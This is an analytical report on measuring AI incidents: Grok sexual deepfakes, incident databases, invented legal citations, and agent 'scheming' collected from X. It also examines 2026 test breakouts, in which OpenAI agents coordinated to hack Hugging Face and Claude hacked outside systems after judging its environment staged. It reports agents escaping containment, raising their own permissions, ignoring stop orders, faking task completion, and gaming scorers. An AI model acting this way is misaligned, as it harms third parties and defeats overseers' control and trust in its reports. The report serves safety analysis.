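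The case for a defect rests on how easily xAI could have prevented the harm as well as on how predictable it was. People on 4chan used Adobe Photoshop to fake nude pictures long before they used AI, and Adobe could surely have foreseen it, but few would call Photoshop defective for that reason. Photoshop takes skill and time to use, and a conventional photo editor cannot detect whose picture is being edited or why. Grok receives a written request that often states the purpose, and it can refuse. It also publishes the result itself, usually in a reply where the person in the photo and their followers may see it.

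In xAI's defense, a person who asks a machine to undress a stranger has chosen to do wrong, and under xAI's terms users "own and are responsible for" what Grok produces. The users knew what they were asking for, and a filter also blocks people who are editing their own holiday photos. But the users' guilt does not excuse the company, just as a thief's guilt does not excuse a hotel that gives room keys to anyone who asks. The users' intent also explains each image better than it explains the increase. X's users did not become 14 times as malicious in a week, although a fashion can tempt people to do things they would not have thought of alone.

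A harder objection concerns what counts as harm. Many countries allow people to make a bikini picture of an adult without their permission, and X's policy partly followed the law. Storyboard18's *EU opens probe into Elon Musk’s X over Grok sexual deepfake images* says that X promised to stop such edits only where they are illegal, whereas Conger and colleagues describe a ban for everyone who uses Grok's account on X. If the standard is local law, the same function could be defective in one country and acceptable in another, whereas a standard based on harm to the person in the picture would apply equally in both.

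The argument about design is not needed for sexualised images of children, because xAI and X say they prohibit them. If Grok made even the 7,000 that Bouchaud's share implies, it was less safe than the companies say they intended.

The argument that users are responsible has also weakened over time. Shortly before Virginia sued, state investigators using a test account found that Grok still turned ordinary photos of real people into sexualised images without asking about consent. When it blocked a request, according to the complaint, its response identified the words that had triggered the filter. By November 2026, xAI could no longer claim that it had underestimated the demand for such images, as it perhaps could in December 2025.

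## Rising counts of AI incidents: what the databases can show

Researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public. Most harms from AI leave no such record, so people usually use incident databases to judge whether harms are increasing. The best known, the AI Incident Database, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. These are only the recorded harms, so the increase could come from more use, a higher rate of harm or a larger share of harms being reported. That share depends partly on what the database's editors decide to look for.

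### How incidents get into the database

An editor's account in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers the 148 entries that the database gained from May through July 2026. That is 1.6 times the quarterly average for 2025, but many of the events were old. Of the first 122 entries, 47 are dated before 2026 and only 41 fall within the three months. The older events include an investment scam dated to 2020 and a patient's stroke in May 2023 during an operation with the TruDi navigation system.

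Late entries also change the totals for past years. At least 37 of the 148 are dated 2025, so the count for that year was still growing seven months after it ended. To compare two years fairly, an analyst would have to count each year's incidents at the same point after it ended, for example in the following April.

The editors' research can also create clusters of entries. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards through earlier coverage. As a result, 15 entries in the batch, a tenth of the total, are about Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occur.

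The mix of incidents has also changed. In MIT's incident tracker, which uses language models to classify the database's entries, fraud and scams made up a larger share every year from 2021 to 2025. The share attributed to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. Someone who clones a voice to commit fraud needs the software to work well, so much of the growth in the database comes from tools that did what their users wanted, and that growth is poor evidence that AI systems malfunction more often.

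The OECD runs another monitor, built from news reports, and notes that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share adjusts for the media's interest in AI but not for how much people use it. It would fall whenever general AI news grew faster than news of incidents, whatever happened to the rate of harm.

### Setting incidents against use

Insurers would like a measure of AI harm relative to use, equivalent to road deaths per mile driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to approximate one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). No single source measures either harm or use, so they built an index of each for 2023 to 2025 by scaling data series to their 2023 values and averaging them.

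| Incident index | Usage index |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database entries about generative or frontier AI | Monthly users of Google's Gemini |
| OpenAI's disclosures: notices received under EU law, its own moderation measures, and reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic's disclosures: banned accounts, and reports to the same clearing house | Daily messages to ChatGPT |
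| Lawsuits about generative or frontier AI | Tokens that models processed for users |
| | Companies' spending on access to models, counted twice |

By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3. Dividing the incident index by the usage index gives 0.196, so recorded incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and it still fell in 44 of 45 versions.

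The exception came when they removed both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, and the ratio rose sharply. They attribute this partly to missing data, which is reasonable because most of the companies' disclosures don't go back to 2023. But the finding therefore relies on the two series that depend most on outsiders' time and attention. If people use AI 19 times as much, journalists and volunteer editors will not record 19 times as many incidents. If they record only two or three times as many, the ratio will fall even if the risk per use stays the same.

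Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of greater public interest in AI. For the rate of harm to have stayed flat, the share of incidents reported would have had to fall to about a fifth of its 2023 level. A drop that large is possible for a database that only roughly doubled its yearly entries over the period.

Another weakness of the lawsuit data is that the researchers' search deliberately included copyright disputes over training data. After removing duplicates and irrelevant cases, they counted 173 suits filed in the three years. Whether a company copied books to build its model has little to do with how many people later use it, so such suits would make the technology look safer per use as its audience grew.

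The companies' disclosures mix harms with successful prevention, because a banned account may have belonged to someone who had not yet hurt anybody. The reported counts can also jump after a single company decision. In 2024 OpenAI removed a large number of shared chat links when it withdrew a feature, and these made up over 80% of the moderation measures it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded these removals because they reflected a change of policy.

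The best-matched comparison takes both the numerator and the denominator from one company. OpenAI's moderation measures, notices and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold. The ratio therefore fell by only an eighth, whereas the combined ratio fell by more than half per year on average. OpenAI may also have become better at finding abuse, in which case actual abuse per message fell by more than an eighth. Either way, this comparison gives much less reason for optimism than the headline figure.

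Some usage series also overstate growth in exposure. Reasoning models write long intermediate text before they answer, so answering the same question now takes many more tokens. Spending on model access rose 25-fold, but a company may spend more because it switched to a more expensive model. As in the hospital example, the technology itself inflates these measures, so dividing incident counts by them makes each unit of use look safer than it is.

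Trout and colleagues call their conclusion "directional but not definitive". They had only three yearly figures, and they note that the incident index combines actual harms, thwarted misuse and unproven allegations. The comparison does show that recorded incidents have grown more slowly than use. In Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm estimate, harm also grew more slowly than conversations. But neither result is much evidence about AI agents, which are a small part of the consumer use that dominates the usage index. Incidents could also become more severe while the ratio of incidents to use falls, since the incident index gives the same weight to a wrong refund policy and a death.

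### Invented citations in court filings

Language models sometimes invent court cases or quotations that look genuine, and lawyers who do not check them include them in filings. At least nine of the 148 entries in Atherton's batch concern false or erroneous legal material in court documents. The tools reportedly involved include ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and CoCounsel, an assistant from the legal research service Westlaw. In one entry, an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on precedents that AI had invented.

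Only one of the nine is dated between May and July 2026, and six are from 2025. Counting them by date of entry would wrongly show a sudden cluster in the summer of 2026.

Growth in use could cause a real increase in such cases even if the models stayed the same. But the error rate and the share of cases that get reported may also be changing, as in the made-up figures below.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
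|---|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 50,000 | 300,000 | × 6 |
| Share filed with an invented citation | 1% | 0.5% | × 0.5 |
| Share of those that someone catches and records | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Recorded cases | 50 | 300 | × 6 |

AI-assisted filings have become half as likely to contain an invented citation, but better detection has hidden the improvement. Recorded cases therefore grow exactly in line with use, which makes increased use look like the only cause.

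Checking citations can lower or raise the number of recorded cases. Fewer errors reach the court if lawyers check before filing, but more of the remaining errors become known if judges and opposing lawyers check afterwards. A well-publicised sanction probably encourages both kinds of checking, so a later rise in recorded cases would not show whether lawyers had become more careless.

The rate of faulty filings also depends on how much of each filing the model writes. If the model invents one citation in 500 and nobody checks, a brief with 20 AI-generated citations has about a 4% chance of containing an invented one, and a brief with 40 has nearly an 8% chance. A lawyer who goes from using AI for one section to using it for the whole brief will therefore produce more faulty filings with the same model. Growth in use still explains this increase, but only if use is measured by the number of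 AI-generated citations rather than the number of filings.

Invented case citations in court filings are one of the few kinds of AI harm that researchers could measure without relying on reports. Court filings are often public, and software can check whether each cited case exists. A random sample of filings from each year would show how common invented cases are, whether or not a judge noticed them. Filings from before chatbots were available would provide a baseline, since lawyers also made mistakes without AI. If the share of filings that cite a nonexistent case doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, researchers would need to check about 23,000 filings from each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. They could then survey lawyers about their use of AI to tell whether the increase came from more use or a higher error rate.

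### Looking for misbehaving agents on X

Newspapers rarely report that a coding agent deleted somebody's files, so researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked for such incidents on X, where software developers often post screenshots of them. Their paper, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what the system's users or developers want. The researchers also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only contrary to instructions.

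Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and narrowed the posts in stages.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI and either scheming or a shocked reaction, with an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model flagged as possible evidence | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicate reports | 698 |

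The scores measure both the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the behaviour. A post gets 2 if it makes a claim without a screenshot or transcript, and 3 if the behaviour could easily be an ordinary error. A 5 requires clear evidence, and a scheming-related explanation must be more plausible than an ordinary one, but the behaviour can be minor. An incident that scores 7 should concern a sceptical expert. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and 30 scored 7 or more.

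The only 8 went to an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After the library's volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, 4.9 times as many. Chance cannot plausibly explain a rise of that size. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to about 53,450. The number that mentioned AI with any negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3.

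Errors in the scoring probably did not create the rise. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 52 posts that two experts had also scored, and it agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But they chose those posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the test provides little evidence of the model's accuracy on the ordinary posts that make up more than 99% of the material. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 2,000 ordinary posts, about 16 of the 65 incidents in the first month and about 27 of the 319 in the last would be false. Genuine incidents would then have risen nearly sixfold, from 49 to 292, so a steady error rate would have made the growth look smaller than it was.

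An error rate that rose over the period would be a greater concern. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored 5, the lowest score that counts, so a small change in what people post could push many more over the threshold. A chatbot's strange remark is easy to dismiss as a mistake, but a coding agent produces a log of the instruction it received and the command it ran. As people moved from chatbots to agents, more of their complaints would have come with clear evidence. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, and better evidence may explain part of that rise.

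### Discussion is not use

Dividing the 4.9-fold rise by the 1.7-fold rise in screened posts leaves a factor of about 2.9. This adjusts for how much people talk about suspicious AI behaviour, but not for how much they use AI agents. If agent use also grew 2.9 times between the two periods, that growth could account for the remaining factor without AI systems misbehaving more often per use.

The adjustment for discussion is uncertain. If people posted more because they had become more willing to report problems, dividing by posts correctly removes the change in the reporting share. But if they posted more because they were using more agents and meeting more problems, the 1.7-fold growth in posts is part of the growth in exposure, and use would have to account for the whole factor of 4.9. The growth in use needed to keep the rate flat is therefore somewhere between 2.9-fold and 4.9-fold.

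The periods are four months apart, so agent use would have had to grow by 30% to 49% a month. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no figures for agent use and say their method cannot supply them. The usage index from the insurance study grew about 4.5-fold a year, equivalent to 1.65-fold in four months. Agent use probably grew faster than AI use in general, because it started from a smaller base and several popular tools were new. The team behind the public Claude Code logs at least tripled the number of sessions it ran simultaneously between February and March 2026, but one team of enthusiasts is weak evidence of how fast other people's use grew.

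| Growth in agent use | Growth in the share of incidents that people post | Implied change in incidents per use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65-fold | None | Rises 3-fold |
| 1.65-fold | 1.7-fold | Rises 1.7-fold |
| 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold | None |
| 4.9-fold | None | None |
| 5-fold | 1.7-fold | Falls by about two fifths |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the increase could come from more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting or a greater propensity to scheme, and that their data cannot reliably track propensity. Their comparison with posts makes it unlikely that discussion of AI produced the whole rise, but it does not show whether any particular agent became more likely to misbehave.

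### New models and new tools

The researchers list ten launches in the period, including new models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Launches came about once a fortnight, so a rise that began on almost any date would have closely followed one. Timing alone therefore cannot show which launch contributed to the rise.

OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model act as a personal agent, is a better candidate than most for explaining the rise because it came out only in November 2025 and cannot have caused any of the October incidents. Every OpenClaw incident since then adds to the rise, although some of its users would otherwise have had trouble with another agent. In one incident, OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. This incident involves both capability expansion, because a chatbot without access to the inbox could not have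 done this, and a defect, because OpenClaw ignored the commands to stop.

A change to Claude may also have contributed. Adaptive thinking, the suspected cause of some of Claude Code's invented facts, became the default setting on 9 February 2026, the first day of the study's final month. Several of the incidents on X involve an agent that falsely claimed to have finished a task, and in one, Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved files when it had not. If the setting caused such incidents, they should have increased faster among users of Claude than among users of other agents.

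Shaffer Shane and colleagues could test both ideas with data they already have, because they grouped posts by product and type of action, such as Claude deleting data, to merge duplicates. Monthly counts for each product would show how much of the rise remains without OpenClaw, and whether incidents involving Claude jumped in February while those involving other products did not. Growth in the use of each product would still complicate the comparison.

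### Finding a defect in a single post

Some of the individual posts are better evidence of a defect than the total number of posts. According to one report, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was running in a read-only mode when it mentioned the restriction in its reasoning, raised its own permissions and wrote a file to disk. Google's Gemini, in a mode that allowed it only to make plans, reportedly started another agent that had permission to change the code. If these transcripts are genuine, the restrictions failed, and engineers can look for the fault without knowing how many sessions went well, as they could with Waymo's cars and the school buses.

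Other cases are harder to interpret. A user asked Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the most damaging incidents may come from misunderstood instructions or a failure to foresee consequences, with no hidden goal. The tool was less safe than it should have been either way, and the cause matters mainly for choosing a fix. Asking for confirmation before a deletion would stop an accidental one but might not stop an agent that looks for ways around its restrictions.

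A post can also be false or exaggerated. The researchers filtered out jokes and promotional material and used their model to assess whether each account was plausible, but they did not routinely contact the people who posted. Links to shared chats are more reliable than screenshots because users cannot edit the linked chats. For agents that work in a command line, however, screenshots are usually the only evidence.

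### The doubling in July 2026

The project continued as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, an increase of 94%, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) presented the July figure as a sharp rise.

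The count rose from 5.3 incidents a day in June to 9.9 in July, but it had already been 10.0 in the last month of the original study. If the Observatory still counts in the same way, July only returned the count to its February and March level. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) gives a record of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, 13% above that level. Software wrote that news brief, so the figure needs confirmation, but if correct, it would explain why the Observatory's count was a record without being much higher than in March.

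Growth in use alone cannot explain a count that halves and then doubles. People are unlikely to have used half as many agents in June as in March, so either incidents per use or the share of incidents reported must have fallen in the spring and recovered in July. At the usage index's rate of growth, use would have risen by about 13% between June and July, so other changes would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.7.

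Publicity may have raised the July count. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the company disclosed the attack mid-month. The news could have led developers to inspect their own agents' logs and post things they would previously have ignored. But the more dramatic details came out too late to affect what people posted in July. According to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, the revelation that about 700 agents had worked together came in late August, the same week the Observatory released its July count.

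Daily counts would test this explanation, because an increase that began on 1 July could not have come from the disclosure. If June's rate had continued through the first half of July, the second half would have needed about 14 incidents a day, nearly three times June's rate, to bring the month's total to 306. The DoNews figure allows a partial check. An average of 11.3 a day over the 30 days from 9 July to 7 August makes 339 incidents, 33 more than in the whole of July. The first seven days of August must therefore have had 33 more incidents than the first eight days of July, so reports were more frequent after the disclosure than before it. A new model or a faulty update in July could have produced the same pattern.

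The count also depends on who posts about incidents. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of this year's cases. It also describes an OpenClaw agent in Australia that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to get its user a place. The stranger could not have known that an AI was responsible, so the incident could become public only because the user found out and mentioned it. As agents spread from programmers to people who do not read logs, incidents could become more common while the number of posts about them stays the same.

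News coverage of one incident count can also add to another. The OECD's monitor logged a news story about the July figure of more than 300 reports as a single incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary refers to "worsening deception and misalignment", but a count of posts cannot support that claim about how AI systems behave. OpenAI's statistic on suicidal users similarly inflated the earlier counts.

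### Data that would separate the explanations

AI companies already hold most of the missing information, because their servers process the agents' requests.

| Possible cause of a rise | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| More agents at work | Daily agent sessions and actions for each product |
| A worse model or a faulty update | Incidents per session by exact version, and the same tasks run on old and new versions |
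| Longer or riskier tasks | Incidents per session within each type of task and level of permission |
| More willingness to post | The share of incidents in a company's own logs that also appear on X |
| A change in scoring | Human scores for a random sample of posts from every month, with the dates hidden |

A company could avoid relying on incident reports by checking a random sample of its own sessions for incidents each month. If one session in 10,000 contains a credible incident, the company would need to check about a million sessions a month to detect a 50% rise in the rate. Customers' privacy would limit what staff could read, but software could do most of the checking.

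Outsiders could estimate the reporting share by searching a second site. Suppose that in one month the Observatory finds 300 incidents on X, a separate search finds 200 on Reddit, and 30 appear in both. The X search then found 15% of the Reddit incidents, which suggests that its 300 are 15% of a total of about 2,000. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The estimated total would be too low if people who post on one site are more likely to post on the other. If that bias stayed constant, though, monthly searches would still show whether the reporting share had risen after a news story. Neither search would find incidents that no user had noticed.

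## AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Several agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were running in developers' own tests, so investigators had much fuller records than users' posts provide. Users who post about a misbehaving agent can rarely show the whole session or say how many other sessions went well.

The largest break-in happened in July, during OpenAI's tests of how well its models could attack software. The tests used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Some reached the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI found that they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it with its own tests four days later.

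OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), therefore counts as a single piece of evidence. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

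### The causes that OpenAI and METR named

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their own work. It also names faults in training and security. METR and Redwood list some of the same causes but give more weight to scale.

| Possible cause | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Named | Named |
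| Long runs | Persistence that it had trained into the model | Budgets that let some agents run for days |
| Messages between agents | Named | Named |
| Many agents launched together | Not part of the combination it describes | Tens of thousands at once |
| Habits rewarded in training | Named | Outside the agreed scope |
| Containment and monitoring | Both needed strengthening | Safeguards outside the agreed scope |

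The evidence on impossible tasks is the most precise. In OpenAI's tests, no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. But unsolved tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that longer reasoning made an agent more likely to join the board. To separate the effect of impossibility from that of longer reasoning, OpenAI could give agents the same budget for impossible tasks and for very hard ones with a known solution.

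According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. That is at least 269 tasks, so if the estimate is right, models have found correct answers to 70 or more of them by some other route.

OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents broke in. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online, while METR thinks most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the expected answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would reject answers they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. If METR is right, this false belief helped to cause the break-in, and without it the agents might have submitted their fake answers and stopped. METR's evidence comes from 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An AI classified their motives,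 and the researchers did not have time to check the results carefully. It found that 97 agents were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records, so many had both motives.

OpenAI also traced the behaviour to training. It reviewed old records and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. In one run, agents also increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Some of these attempts earned a reward, which made similar attempts more likely. The internal model had been in training during weeks when agents could already use a message board and sometimes the internet. A gap in containment in the spring therefore probably helped create the tendency that led agents to exploit another gap in July.

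Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and an internal OpenAI team noticed late that month. After a security alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. On 6 July OpenAI replaced a shared service that agents had compromised, and on 7 July it resumed its tests. An investigator who looked only at the week before the break-in would have missed the earlier signs and could have blamed either of these changes. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

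The replacement on 6 July was also an unplanned test of what would happen once the weakness was removed. It wiped the old messages and closed the route that agents had used to gain control of the service. Agents were communicating again within about a day of the restart, so the weakness OpenAI had repaired was not the reason they looked for each other.

### Misconfigured tests at other companies

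Other developers soon disclosed similar events. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, involving three models, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 computers belonging to people with no connection to the test.

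Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That figure may greatly understate the risk, because a run without a working connection could not have reached anybody. IST does not report how many runs had a working connection, but if 2,000 did, the rate among them would be about one in 333.

A misconfiguration was one cause of these incidents, since Claude could not have entered the organisations' systems without a connection. The incidents also depended on the model, because a weaker one might have failed to get into a real system and a more cautious one might have stopped. The same misconfiguration could have occurred many times before without anyone noticing, which would make it a latent defect.

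IST cites some evidence of such a change at OpenAI, where earlier models reportedly gave up when they met the same obstacle. But IST dates OpenAI's statement about this to 20 July, a day before the company announced its part in the break-in, so the statement may concern a different incident.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give a better reason to look beyond misconfiguration. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain why some of them took actions that nobody had authorized. In the most serious case, according to IST, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

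The agents also differed in what they understood. In one of Anthropic's runs, Claude reasoned that its plan would be a real attack on the real internet and was "not okay", then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. In a sample of transcripts from OpenAI's tests, METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and many that recognised it was out of bounds. Accurate instructions might have prevented some of Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's agents ignored instructions that limited them to one method.

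IST asks whether incidents at two leading companies within weeks of each other mean that their models have crossed the same capability threshold. The disclosures were closer together than the incidents themselves. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and its review came after the news about Hugging Face. One disclosure can prompt other companies to search their records, so announcements can cluster whether or not the models have become more capable.

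### Four explanations and how to test them

These incidents have four main explanations, and each one predicts something different.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty containment | Older models also get out if the same gap is open | Run one model with the gap open and closed |
| More capable models | Older models try and fail where newer ones succeed | Ask old and new models to carry out the same attack in a sealed simulation |
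| Stronger tendency to exceed instructions | Newer models try more often, even when it takes little skill | Give old and new models an easy chance to break a rule |
| More runs | Incidents grow in proportion to runs | Compare incidents per run for the same model and setting |

IST finds that the incidents had three conditions in common: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was some path to the internet. Each may have been necessary. But if nearly all cybersecurity tests met the same conditions, those conditions cannot explain why these tests went wrong and the others did not. To find out, investigators would also have to look at uneventful tests.

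OpenAI says the system it has since installed to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, better monitoring could have stopped the attack, but the lack of it does not explain why the agents attempted the attack.

Increased use is a less simple explanation here than it is for car crashes, because the agents could recruit each other. Suppose one agent in 10,000 starts a message board, and a tenth of the agents running alongside it join. If a company runs 30,000 agents in 30 separate batches of 1,000, about three batches should develop a board of about 100 members, for an expected total of roughly 290 members. If it runs all 30,000 together, there is a 95% chance of a board with about 3,000 members, for an expected total of about 2,850.

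Both cases have the same number of runs, but the second involves ten times as many agents. More exposure can therefore raise the rate of harm per run, contrary to the usual assumption that harm grows in proportion to use. METR found a similar effect in July. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Counting these agents as hundreds of independent failures would exaggerate how often an agent starts an attack on its own.

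### Why the shares of blame do not add up

Suppose a developer introduces a new model and also loosens its containment. The invented figures below are incidents per 10,000 runs.

| | Tight containment | Loose containment |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 4 |
| New model | 6 | 81 |

The rate rises from 1 to 81, an increase of 80. Tightening the containment again would cut it to 6, removing 75 of the 80, or 94%. Going back to the old model instead would cut it to 4, removing 77, or 96%. Each change seems responsible for almost all of the increase, and the two shares add up to 190%.

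The shares are very different if the developer starts from the old arrangement and makes each change separately. Loosening containment around the old model adds 3 incidents, and introducing the new model under tight containment adds 5. The other 72 of the 80 incidents happen only when both changes are made.

Whichever change comes last will therefore appear to cause most of the increase. If the new model arrives first, the rate goes from 1 to 6 to 81, and 75 incidents are attributed to the loosened containment. If containment loosens first, the rate goes from 1 to 4 to 81, and 77 incidents are attributed to the new model. Averaging the two orders assigns 39 incidents to containment and 41 to the model. These add up to 80, but only by the convention of splitting the 72 shared incidents equally.

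The developer can choose a repair without dividing the blame. Restoring containment removes most of the harm and keeps the better model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's aims match its developer's) as of security. That is a good reason to repair both, but it doesn't mean each deserves 50% of the blame.

In a follow-up, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI replaced the sparse instructions it uses in research with the instructions and supporting software from its products. This drop does not measure the model's share of the blame, because a model with no tendency to break out would have been safe in either setup.

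The result may not apply to the model that led the attack. OpenAI stopped running that model by 25 July, so it must have used other models for the experiment unless it did the experiment within days of discovering the break-in.

### Rates per run in AISI's tests

Counts of user-reported misconduct don't give a rate because they don't include the total number of runs. AISI recorded the total in its July tests and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 4% to 15%, because there were so few runs.

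IST attributes 15 of the 17 actions it counts to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures do not show which model was more prone to such actions. If Mythos 5 had made about 108 of the 122 runs, the two models would have had the same number of actions per run. One run can also contain several actions, so a single agent can account for most of the count.

The Hugging Face figures are also hard to interpret without the number of runs each model made. OpenAI's internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the same set of tasks behind the same containment, and the internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. That share would suggest a large difference between the models if each had made half the runs, but no difference if the internal model had made 95% of them. METR gives only a rough total of at least tens of thousands of runs, and OpenAI removed some of the numbers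 before publication.

AISI's September simulation is more informative because it gives a rate for each model. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If those were the counts, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time between two equally prone models.

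If AISI gave both models the same tasks, tools, containment and budgets, none of these can explain the difference. The number of runs cannot explain it either, because both figures are rates. What remains is the difference between the models, which includes both ability and tendency:

share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs. Astra would then have succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%, and the whole gap in completed attacks would come from ability. If both instead succeeded in 80% of their attempts, Astra would have attempted an attack in about 37% of runs and Sol in 8%, and the gap would come from their tendency to attack. The completed attacks are consistent with both explanations. Counting failed attempts would help distinguish them, though a model that predicts it would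 fail may not try.

Neither the 8% nor the 29.2% is a rate for ordinary use. AISI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests, and it was testing skill at cyberattacks, which few customers ask for. OpenAI's experiment suggests that product instructions can also make a large difference. If they reduced Astra's rate a hundredfold, 29.2% would become about 0.3%, but nobody has shown that they would. Simulations can also mislead in either direction. A model may behave worse when it suspects that nothing is real, as Claude did when it decided that the real internet was simulated, or better when it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

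### Tracing a single incident through its causes

Rates can show which model or setting is more dangerous, but not why a particular agent acted as it did. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a framework for investigating why, based on methods used for accidents in aviation and other industries. They distinguish three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, training methods, standing instructions and supporting software. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or misleading information. These two kinds of factor lead to cognitive errors, which are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

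The Hugging Face break-in has causes of all three kinds.

| Kind of cause | In the break-in | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training that rewarded shortcuts; sparse research instructions | Training records, instructions and access to the model |
| Contextual | Impossible tasks; a shared service with security flaws; messages from other agents | Task files, tool versions and permissions, and the messages |
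| Cognitive | A false belief about the scorer; a decision to continue after recognising a limit | A full log of the agent's actions and its written reasoning |

Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Public databases seldom hold this information because an agent's reasoning or browser history can be private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a company should include in its incident report from what it should keep and give to investigators on request.

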